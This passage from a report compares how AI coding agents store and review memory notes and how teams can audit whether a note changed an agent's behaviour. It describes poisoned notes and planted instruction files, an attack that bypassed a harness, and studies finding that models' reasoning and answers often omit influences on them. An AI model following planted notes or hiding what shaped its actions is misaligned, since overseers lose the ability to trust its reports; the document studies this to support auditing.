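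The table compares the products, including Computer History, which OpenAI added to the ChatGPT app for Mac on 13 August 2026 to replace Chronicle. According to *Computer History* (Vaughan, 2026), it records clicks, typing activity and switches between apps, but takes no screenshots. OpenAI's servers turn these records into notes that Codex can read. The last column gives the dates of the documentation, announcements or reports behind each row.

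| Product | Default | Who can switch it off | Who can read and delete notes | Approval before storage | Date |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code, auto memory | On | The developer, and probably the employer | The developer, on their own machine | None documented | June and August 2026 |
| Codex, memories | Off | The developer, and probably the employer | The developer, on their own machine | None documented | June 2026 |
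| Computer History | Off | The user or the employer | The user | None for single notes | August and September 2026 |
| Copilot, repository facts | On for individual plans, off for organisations | The user, the repository's administrators or the organisation | Repository owners | A permission prompt, at least in some sessions | May and June 2026 |
| Copilot, preferences | Same as for facts | The user or the organisation | The user and, on business plans, administrators | Same as for facts | May and June 2026 |
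| Gemini CLI, Auto Memory | Off | The developer | The developer | Yes, in an inbox | August 2026 |
| Cursor, Memories | Off in the first beta | The user | The user until version 2.1, disputed since | Yes, from July 2025, for notes written in the background | June 2025 to January 2026 |

### Defaults and switches

A Claude Code user can turn auto memory off with the `/memory` command, a line in the project's settings or an environment variable. An employer can probably turn it off for all its staff. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, as of August 2026, an organisation can distribute a policy with the same keys as an ordinary settings file, which include the switch for auto memory. It can also set different policies for different groups of developers.

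Codex has separate settings for writing notes and for using them. A developer investigating a confidential bug could let Codex use its old notes but stop it from writing new ones based on the current conversation. This can be set for one conversation or for all of them. Another setting keeps every session that used web search or outside tools out of memory. This should block many of the ways a stranger's text could reach the notes, but it would also exclude a lot of ordinary work.

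Employers can restrict Codex through a requirements file that staff cannot override. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (as of June 2026), this file can lock Codex's feature flags on or off. The Memories feature has such a flag, so a company can probably force it off, although OpenAI's examples cover other features. If the company delivers the requirements from OpenAI's cloud, Codex applies them on a "best-effort basis" and runs without them when it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch a new one. A company that must keep memory off would be safer installing the file on each machine.

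OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how administrators can allow "shared memory" and "improved memory" for particular roles. It doesn't specify whether either setting covers the notes that Codex keeps on a developer's machine, so Codex may still take notes after an administrator turns both settings off.

GitHub has changed Copilot's defaults since the launch in January 2026. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the switch from opt-in to opt-out for individual subscribers on 4 March. For organisations, an administrator still has to enable the feature, after which each user can opt out. At the end of May, Copilot stored personal preferences only for Pro and Pro+ subscribers, but by 26 June GitHub's documentation said it stored them for business plans too. An organisation that had enabled the feature to store facts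 about its code could therefore have found it storing its staff's preferences a month later.

Turning memory off doesn't necessarily delete anything. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced a switch that lets a repository's administrators stop Copilot from storing or reading facts about the repository. Existing facts stay in storage, and the switch doesn't affect users' preferences. If Lendbook's administrators turned memory off because of one bad fact and back on a week later, Copilot could presumably read that fact again.

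### Codex memories in Europe

Codex memories are now available in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI excluded all three at launch, and its documentation still listed the exclusion at the start of June 2026. *Codex CLI in Europe* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the change to 16 June. Memories are off by default in those regions, according to OpenAI's changelog entry, reposted on its community forum as *Now in Europe*.

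In early June they were off by default everywhere. The changelog mentions the default only for Europe. OpenAI may have changed it elsewhere, or may just have wanted to reassure European users.

OpenAI's June documentation and changelog entry give no reason for the delay or the European default. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* attributes the default to stricter privacy requirements. The outlet's explanation is plausible because OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for the same regions and, according to Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture*, left those regions out again when it launched Computer History in August.

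### Gemini CLI's review inbox

Suppose a Lendbook developer uses Gemini CLI and has told it in several sessions to run only the loan tests. If the developer has turned on the experimental Auto Memory feature, Google's *Auto Memory* (as of August 2026) describes what happens next:

1. When the developer starts Gemini CLI, a background service looks for earlier sessions in the project that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten messages from the user.
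2. The service takes a lock, so that only one extraction runs at a time, and checks which sessions it has already processed.
3. An extraction agent reads the promising sessions and drafts changes to memory, or skills for procedures that recur. It drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs end here.
4. The agent puts its drafts in the project's inbox. It can't edit the active memory files, the settings or the project's GEMINI.md.
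5. The harness checks that each draft is in a valid format. It does a trial run of changes to existing skills, and it restricts changes to memory to a list of permitted files.
6. A message tells the developer how many drafts are waiting.
7. The developer opens the inbox with `/memory inbox`. Each change to memory appears as a diff, which marks the lines it would add or remove, and the developer applies or dismisses it. An applied change takes effect in the current session.

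Here the developer would see a proposed line about running only the loan tests. They could dismiss it, or apply it and then narrow the wording in the memory file. No session loads the draft until the developer applies it. If the developer turns Auto Memory off, pending drafts stay on disk but have no effect.

If the developer tells Gemini CLI to remember the shortcut, the note can bypass the inbox. Approval also comes too late to keep the conversation private, because the extraction agent may already have sent parts of it to the model. Google instructs that agent to remove passwords and other secrets, but again, a model may fail to follow the instruction.

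Google doesn't let the inbox propose changes to a project's shared GEMINI.md, so one developer's approval can't turn a private habit into a rule for the team. The restriction also prevents developers from sharing useful facts about the database with colleagues this way.

### Cursor's approval step and what became of it

Cursor introduced approval more than a year earlier. According to Cursor, by November 2025 a second model ran in the background and extracted memories that seemed relevant from the conversation, and the working agent could also save a memory when the user asked or when it identified something important.

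Cursor 1.2 added "user approvals for background-generated memories to preserve trust", according to Cursor's release note. An unofficial copy of the note, Cursor Fan's *Cursor 1.2* (2025), gives the date as 3 July 2025. The company's forum announcement, also called *Cursor 1.2*, says users could edit a memory before approving it.

In the forum thread *Memories on start up?*, a user describes opening Cursor and finding a pop-up in the corner with a proposed memory and a choice to accept or deny it. The user accepted, although nobody had told them that the feature existed or how it worked.

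In November 2025, memories disappeared from Cursor's settings. An apparent support reply in *Are my memories gone?* (2025) says Cursor had "intentionally removed" the feature from version 2.1 and that users could export their memories into Cursor's rules files. *Memories not showing* gives the exact version as 2.1.17. Neither reply gives a reason. The user who asked about the missing memories guessed that they were almost the same as rules, which may be right.

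Cursor may not have removed the feature. In December, a user of version 2.2 wrote in *Can't clear memories* that the agent still had access to 32 memories, with no way to delete them. In January 2026, a support reply in *Memory tool dissapeared* contradicted the earlier ones, saying that Cursor had removed only the interface for managing memories and that users could delete them all by telling the agent to. The user answered that the agent had already reported having no tool for this.

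An agent's report about its own tools isn't reliable evidence either way. But Cursor users who lost the settings page could only ask the agent, because Cursor apparently kept memories on its own servers. A reply in the thread *0.51*, written as if by the company, describes both the memories and their index as stored on "our infrastructure". Claude Code users who lost the `/memory` command could still open the memory folder.

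### The case for approval before storage

When an agent turns a remark into a note, the person who made the remark is often still there and knows what they meant. A Lendbook developer shown the proposed note "For small changes, pytest tests/loans is enough" could reply at once that the remark applied only to one busy afternoon. The developer is also well placed to notice when a note is broader than the original request, which was a common fault in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

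Checking a note before the agent stores it also protects every session that would have loaded it. If the agent uses a bad note every workday and somebody finds it after three weeks, the note has already affected about 15 days of sessions. A developer who sees a proposed memory about something they never discussed might also catch text that came from a stranger's bug report.

Approval wouldn't have stopped Cisco's attack, which bypassed the harness. Approval also works only if the reader recognises a bad note, and some of the harmful notes in Liang and colleagues' experiment would probably look acceptable in a pop-up.

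The most obvious drawback of requiring approval is the interruption. A prompt in the middle of a difficult bug makes the developer think about future sessions when they are trying to finish this one. An unattended agent would have to wait or discard the note. Zagens, a small open-source coding tool, lets its model save memories without approval. Its developers explain in the source code that the memory tool can change only the user's own memory file, so it doesn't need the same check as a shell command. This is a reasonable view of the immediate risk, but a saved memory can later influence which shell commands the agent chooses.

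Developers may also approve notes without reading them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 notes, ten of them bad. If the developer reads half of the notes and recognises 80% of the bad ones they read, they reject 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 bad notes on average. The other six go into memory with a person's apparent approval, which might make colleagues less likely to question them.

GitHub, Google and Cursor give no acceptance rates in the material that describes these reviews, and a rate alone would be weak evidence of how well developers review notes. The developer in the example accepts 96% of the notes, while a perfect reviewer would accept 90%. Figures on how often developers accept ordinary permission prompts have the same weakness, since most of the commands may be fine. A better test would be to mix known bad notes into the proposals and count how many of them developers reject.

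Finally, a developer who never opens Gemini CLI's inbox gets nothing from Auto Memory, because its notes can't help until someone approves them. The average loss may be small, since memory brought little gain in independent benchmarks, but a few of the unapproved notes could be valuable, such as a warning about a command that deletes data.

### Prompts, batches, version control and later correction

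A person can check a note at several points, and the methods differ most in what happens when nobody does the checking.

| Method | Time of the check | Who checks | If nobody checks |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Prompt for each note | During the session | The developer | The agent waits or discards the note |
| Inbox | Hours or days later, before the note is in use | The developer | The note never takes effect |
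| Version control | Before the change joins the shared file | A colleague | The change waits |
| Later correction | After the note may have affected work | Whoever finds it | The note stays in use |

An inbox interrupts the developer less than separate prompts and makes it possible to compare proposals. However, Gemini CLI's three-hour wait means the developer judges a note when the session that prompted it is no longer fresh in their memory. A long backlog would also encourage people to approve everything at once.

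Keeping memory in version control lets a colleague who wasn't part of the conversation review it, and that colleague may know that the team has a rule about tests. It also keeps a history of changes. But review takes up the colleague's time, and the whole team can see the text, so version control would be a poor way to store one developer's preference for short answers.

Correcting notes later takes the least work at first, because most notes never need it. But someone has to find the bad ones, and products differ in how much they help. Claude Code's notes are easy to open and edit, while OpenAI advises Codex users not to rely on editing their notes by hand. When a Copilot user asks the agent to forget something, the agent points them to the right settings page and, where voting is available, votes the memory down.

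Treating all notes alike seems wasteful. A note on how a developer likes commit messages can be corrected later, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to notice. A note deserves approval if it lets the agent skip a check or act without asking, or if it will reach other people. GitHub's prompt partly addresses notes that reach other people. Since May 2026, it has shown the developer whether an entry will be a preference that only they can see or a fact visible to every contributor.

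### Where developers, teams and employers want different things

Individual users and repository owners share control of Copilot Memory. GitHub enables it per user. A Lendbook developer who opts out stops producing facts, but colleagues with write access can still produce them, and those facts still guide the colleagues' agents. A contributor who notices a wrong fact needs a repository owner to delete it. This is inconvenient for the contributor but reasonable for the team, because deleting a fact affects everyone.

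The slow-test advice creates the same kind of conflict. It saves the developer six minutes per change, but whoever is working when the reminders fail has to deal with the consequences of a missed bug. The developer has little reason to delete the note, even after learning that it breaks a team rule.

On Copilot's business plans, a developer's preferences belong to the "billing entity", the organisation that pays for the licence. Its administrators can view, export or delete them for one person or for everyone. Users on any plan can also see and delete their own preferences.

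This arrangement has some advantages for the developer as well as the employer. Copilot retrieves only the preferences owned by the organisation paying for the current session, so a freelancer's habits from one client shouldn't appear in work for another. Codex uses a single folder for all projects, so it lacks this separation. But the separation would also force a developer who changes jobs to start again, which some people would mind. The user who lost their Cursor memories had added one after each of the AI's mistakes and called the memories a "competitive advantage".

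In ChatGPT, by contrast, merging a personal account into a company's workspace also merges the memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. Someone who merges accounts could therefore bring private material into a work account. The merged memories are ChatGPT's, not Codex's local notes.

An employer might want notes deleted quickly so that a stolen laptop reveals less, but after a serious error it might want to know what the agent had stored. Claude Code makes both harder because it keeps its notes on each developer's machine, with no expiry date.

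The divergence is greater with Computer History, which records the user's own activity as well as the agent's. An administrator has to allow it before each person can choose whether to use it. The user can limit it to certain apps and delete single entries or everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day. Vaughan recommends listing the apps it may record rather than the ones it must ignore, so that it doesn't record a newly installed app by accident. The notes are unencrypted, so an employer with administrative access to the Mac could probably read them even without a feature for doing so.

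### When a note describes a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including text that a model wrote. The UK and Switzerland have similar laws. If Lendbook's agent notes that a named borrower didn't receive a reminder, the library has the same basic duties as for an entry in its database. The exemption for a person's purely private activities doesn't cover work for a library.

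Article 6 requires a legal basis for keeping the information, such as a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests. Article 5 requires the library to collect data for a stated purpose, keep only what that purpose requires, keep it accurate and delete it when the purpose ends. Debugging a reminder could be a legitimate purpose, but a note that still names the borrower a year after the fix would be hard to defend. Copilot's 28-day limit doesn't guarantee deletion, because using an entry can restart the 28 days.

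The borrower can also ask for a copy of the data, corrections and, with some exceptions, erasure. The library normally has one month to respond. To answer fully, it would need to search every developer's notes, including the folders on their laptops. Editing Codex's text files might leave a copy in its local database. A search for the borrower's name would miss a note about "the user with the overdue atlas", even though that description may still identify the person.

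In *Agent Memory Governance*, Vaughan (2026) matches Codex's settings to obligations under the GDPR and companies' own retention policies. These settings can limit what Codex keeps, but they can't supply a legal basis for keeping a note or find copies of it on another machine. It is easier to leave personal details out of the note. For example, "Reminders fail for accounts without an email address" preserves everything a later session needs without identifying anyone.

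In the United States, a company that handles patients' health information for a hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenAI's agreement doesn't cover improved memory in ChatGPT, so OpenAI turns that feature off by default in its healthcare and regulated workspaces and tells customers not to enter patients' information when using it.

Under the GDPR, employees have a right to see notes about themselves and to have mistakes corrected. GitHub's rule that the billing entity owns a preference determines who controls it within the product, but doesn't remove those rights. A colleague named in a quotation has the same rights, but may never learn that the quotation exists.

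In Europe, an employer that wanted to use employees' Computer History notes would usually need a legal basis other than their personal opt-in. European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely to an employer's use of their data, because refusing might have bad consequences for them. The employer would also have to tell its staff what the notes contain, why it uses them and how long it keeps them.

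## Can an audit show which remembered text changed the agent's behaviour?

An audit can usually show what an agent has stored and, with some preparation, what the harness loaded into a session. Finding out whether a note changed the agent's behaviour takes an experiment, because the records that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub describe for their products aren't enough to tell.

Suppose Lendbook's agent commits a small change to the loans page after running only the loan tests. The change breaks the reminders, and nobody notices for a week. The team suspects the note that recommends skipping the slow tests, and an auditor could ask four things about it:

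1. What does the note say now?
2. Who or what wrote it, when, and on what evidence? The record of this is the note's provenance.
3. Did the harness load it, or the model open it, in the session that made the change?
4. Would the agent have run the reminder tests if the note hadn't been there?

Readable memory files show what text is stored now, but not whether it changed the agent's behaviour. If Claude Code skips the tests, a developer can open its memory folder and find advice to do so, but the wording may have changed since the session, or the agent may never have opened the file. Even if the agent did read the advice, it might have skipped the tests anyway.

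### The records that products keep

Claude Code gives each note a type and the time of its last change. Anthropic mentions no version history, so new wording replaces the old. Claude Code records the time when the model writes the file, so a manual edit might leave the old date in place. If a developer manually narrowed the slow-test advice after the incident, an auditor could find a harmless note that seemed to predate the commit.

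The interface also shows messages such as "Recalled 2 memories" when the model reads from the folder. The examples in the documentation give only a number, not the names or text of the notes.

A team can keep a more lasting record with `InstructionsLoaded`, a hook that runs whenever Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md or a rules file. According to the third-party *HOOKS README*, it supplies the file's path, the kind of memory, the reason for loading, and any file that triggered the load. belljun3395's *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec* adds that every hook receives the session's identifier and the location of its transcript, so the team can match the log to a conversation. Neither list includes the file's text, so the log would show that CLAUDE.md loaded on a certain day but not what it contained. For a shared file, version control can supply the missing text if the developer had no uncommitted edits.

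The hook has two larger gaps. Anthropic describes it as covering CLAUDE.md and rules files, which leaves out the agent's notes. It also doesn't run when Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly, as it would at Lendbook, though it does run if a CLAUDE.md imports the AGENTS.md.

Codex keeps more information about where its notes came from. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the source session's path and git information to the memory files. The local database also marks which extracted memories the last consolidation used, according to OpenAI. An auditor could use these records to trace a note to a set of sessions, but the records may not show which session supplied a particular sentence. The folder's git baseline doesn't preserve earlier wordings, because Codex resets it.

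Codex also comes closest to recording which memories the model uses. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), Codex prompts the model to cite the memory files and lines it relied on, and bases its use counts on those citations. A Chinese blog post, *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, adds that the model puts the citations at the end of its final reply, with identifiers for the source sessions.

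In Codex, the model chooses which notes to cite, and its single list of citations at the end of a task doesn't connect a note to a particular command. The cited line numbers can also become useless once the next consolidation rewrites the file. Codex loads up to 5,000 tokens of summary at the start of a session, and a sentence in that summary could affect the work without the model citing it.

Copilot's code citations point to the evidence for a fact but don't record which sessions used it. The sample memory that GitHub published has a field for the reason but none for the writer, the session or earlier versions. Only contributors with write permission can cause Copilot to store a fact about a repository, which narrows the search for the fact's source but doesn't identify it. GitHub doesn't explain whether the old version is kept when an agent stores a corrected one.

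Some other agents keep fuller logs. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands records compaction as events in a persistent log, so someone can replay how the history became shorter. A plain transcript, by contrast, may include text that the model no longer had when it acted. Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe produce traces in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for recording a program's steps. A trace could show that the agent opened a note just before it chose a test command, but that order doesn't prove that the note caused the choice.

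### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking the agent which remembered text changed its behaviour is unreliable. In a new session, the model has no access to its earlier reasoning unless someone supplies the record. If the team gives it the note and the faulty commit, it can easily produce a plausible story that connects them. An explanation from the original session is better evidence, but these explanations often omit things that influenced the model.

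*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges the influence of hints that change their answers. Each of 12 open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 53.9% for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, which are probably the closest to a remembered preference.

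A keyword search found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it, but the answers may also be too short to include it. Either way, someone who reads only the final answers will miss many of the acknowledgments.

These rates depend partly on the scoring. Young reports that three scoring methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Young also cites two earlier studies. In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the MemDev-Bench team) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. That pattern would be a problem for an audit of memory, because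 most notes are supposed to be helpful and the agent might not acknowledge them.

These were mostly quizzes and puzzles, but coding agents have similar gaps. In the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues, OpenCode's models rarely told the user about the planted files, and what their reasoning revealed depended on how a file was worded. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the forceful files an attack in a third of its sessions, but never the mild ones. A harmful note with a reasonable tone may therefore be less likely to produce a warning in the log.

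Even a clear statement in a model's reasoning can mislead an auditor. On one task, DeepSeek described the forceful file as an attempt to make it write unsafe code and decided to disregard it, but its code was still insecure. With the mild file, it didn't mention the file, and its code was also insecure. Its code was secure only when there was no file. An auditor who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that neither file affected the code. But each condition was run only once, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference between the code written with and without a file.

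The written reasoning still has some value. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on pairs of tasks in which a file was either locked or free to move. With their own reasoning, the models never moved the locked file. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for the unlocked version, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104. They had moved the unlocked file in 45 and 41 pairs, respectively, so their actions followed the written reasoning closely.

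A note can still shape that reasoning without being named in it. Claude Code also records only summaries of the model's thinking, which could omit the relevant step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an audit based on reasoning is unsound if the reasoning doesn't reflect the model's actual computation. The Lendbook team would have good reason to investigate the slow-test note if the agent mentioned it, but they shouldn't rule the note out if the agent didn't.

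### The removal test

A removal test compares what the agent does with and without the note. For Lendbook, the team could run it like this:

1. Decide what counts as the behaviour in question. Here, it is committing a change without running the reminder tests.
2. Restore the project, instruction files and notes to their state at the start of the original session, on a test machine with the same model, harness version and settings.
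3. Make a second copy without the suspected note. In Claude Code, this means removing both the topic file and its line in the index.
4. Give both copies the same request several times. Reset everything before each run, so that a note written in one run can't affect the next.
5. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

Suppose the agent skips the reminder tests in 8 of 10 runs with the note and 3 of 10 without it. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so this gap could have arisen by chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely chance is to produce a gap at least this large. The agent skipped the tests in 11 of the 20 runs. If the note made no difference, those 11 were equally likely to be any of the 20, and there are 167,960 ways to choose them. In 5,860 of these, at least eight fall among the ten runs with the note, which gives a probability of 3.5%. Counting gaps at least as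 large in the other direction doubles it to about 7% (p ≈ 0.07).

The percentages are the same with 16 of 20 runs against 6 of 20, but p is about 0.004. The team should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks significant makes a false alarm more likely. The 40 runs would cost about $50 at the price per task that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for Claude Code.

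The test measures how much the note changes the odds, so it can't prove that the note caused the failure in the original session. Suppose the agent's true rate of skipping the tests is 80% with the note and 30% without it, and the note never makes the agent run tests it would otherwise have skipped. Out of 100 sessions with the note, the agent would skip the tests in 80, and in 30 of those it would have skipped them anyway. The chance that the original failure depended on the note is then 50 in 80, or about 63%. That is enough to justify deleting the note, though the agent might well have made the same mistake without it.

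A third group of runs with an unrelated note of similar length would help separate the effect of the advice from the effect of extra text. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add a harmless file for this reason, and to run each condition at least three times.

Exact reruns aren't always possible. The model's maker may have withdrawn the version involved, and a team can't restore notes if nobody kept the old text. GitHub also selects recent repository facts for each Copilot session, so a rerun may use different ones.

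### When several notes give the same advice

When notes give the same advice, the team can miss their influence by removing them one at a time, as with overlapping rules in an instruction file. Suppose Lendbook's agent has also stored "User prefers quick feedback, so avoid long test runs." The table gives invented rates for the four combinations of the two notes.

| Notes available | Sessions that skip the reminder tests |
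| :--- | ---: |
| Neither | 30% |
| Only the slow-test advice | 80% |
| Only the preference for quick feedback | 80% |
| Both | 80% |

Removing either note alone leaves the rate at 80%, while removing both cuts it to 30%. The team could also start with neither note and add each one separately. This would show that both affect the rate, but it would miss notes that work only in combination, such as one that defines a "small change" and another that lists the tests to skip for it.

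Testing every combination of notes is impractical when there are more than a few. A sensible first step is to remove all the notes on the subject together and, if the behaviour changes, put them back one at a time.

The note may also have led to changes outside memory. For example, an agent in an earlier session might have followed it and added a `make quick-test` command to the project, which a later agent could use without opening the note. Removing the note wouldn't remove that command, so the test would understate the note's total effect.

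### Research on attribution and provenance

Researchers have developed several ways to trace behaviour to memory, but most of the tests involved agents other than coding agents. *ConMem* (2026) generates two answers to the same question, one with a memory and one without it. An auditor then labels the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky, separately from judging the quality of the answers, since one answer can be better than the other by chance. ConMem deals with personalised replies, where the effect of a memory is often easier to see than in a coding session with hundreds of tool calls.

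Removing a memory could also change behaviour simply by disrupting the agent. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) addresses this in robots by replacing a memory as well as removing it. When the researchers gave a robot a memory of the opposite history, its behaviour shifted towards the target in that memory, even though that target was wrong. In another test, removing the memory caused 12 failures in tasks the robots had previously completed, and restoring it reversed all 12. Lendbook's team could replace the note with advice to run every test. If the agent then ran the reminder tests more often than it did with no note, that would be stronger evidence that it was following the advice.

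The effect of a memory can also depend on when the agent sees it. In website tasks, *The Compliance Trap* (2026) provides the same text only at the first step, at every step, or only after the first few actions. It then tests whether the memory changes an action, whether the change persists, and whether the agent recovers from it. Similarly, a note could lead a coding agent to start with the quick tests. If the agent still ran the full set before committing, the note would have changed an action but not the outcome.

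An auditor can also leave the memory alone and change the task. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. When a new question mentioned Tuesday but asked only for the total, the agent recognised that the answer was 61 but still doubled it to 122. The case also illustrates why an auditor shouldn't infer an agent's action from what it seems to know.

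Work on provenance is closer to coding. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores corrections to database queries and code edits with what changed, the results of the checks, and the conditions for using each correction. These records would help an auditor see why a memory exists, but the system is meant to improve later work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a context file with a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the text and changes whenever the text does. The harness uses the same version for a whole session and checks it on reload. The account comes from the author's own systems and includes no measurements.

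Some experiments on coding agents, including those by Santos de Moura and colleagues and by Mehtiyev and colleagues, have removed text to test its effect, but the researchers already knew which text to test. None of these studies started with a real failure and searched a coding agent's own notes for the cause, so it is unclear how well the methods would work in an actual investigation.

### The minimum record

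To reconstruct an incident, a team needs at least the following:

| Record | What it should contain |
| :--- | :--- |
| Every version of each note and instruction file | The full text, a fingerprint and the time of the change |
| The origin of each version | The person, model or other program that wrote it, the session, and the message or code behind it |
| What reached the model | The fingerprint of each file the harness loaded, how much of it loaded, and any note the model opened, with the time |
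| The conditions of the session | The user's request, the model, the harness version, the settings and the project's starting commit |
| What the agent did | Its commands and their results, any approvals, and the resulting commit |

For Lendbook's incident, the entry for the session might look like this, with the full text of each version in a separate store:

```
session 7c1e, 30 November, 14:02
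request:  "Sort the loans page by due date"
start:    commit 4be20a, model and harness versions, settings
loaded:   AGENTS.md (91f3), MEMORY.md (c05a, all lines)
14:05     opened feedback_testing.md (2d7b)
14:19     ran pytest tests/loans: passed
14:21     created commit 88d1f0
```

The team could use this to recover the exact note and set up a removal test. Without the fingerprints, the team could only assume that the current notes matched the ones the agent had used.

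A team can assemble much of this record for Claude Code with hooks. A hook that runs at the start of a session could copy the index of notes and compare its fingerprint with that of the last known version. Other hooks could log each note the model opens or changes. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* suggests a hook for logging all file modifications. A hook on the file tools would miss changes made by other programs, but Claude Code's `FileChanged` hook runs when a chosen file changes, whatever wrote it.

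By default, Claude Code usually continues if a hook fails, so a missing log entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. For some events, a team can make Claude Code block the action when the hook fails.

The log should be somewhere that the agent and other programs on the developer's machine can't edit, because malware that can rewrite notes could also rewrite a local log. The team also has to keep the log for longer than Claude Code keeps transcripts by default, because a note can affect the agent's work for months. Old versions of the notes can contain personal details that someone has since deleted, so the team should limit who can read those versions and set a date for deleting them. Keeping only the fingerprints would avoid storing those details, but a fingerprint can only confirm that a surviving copy matches and can't restore deleted text.
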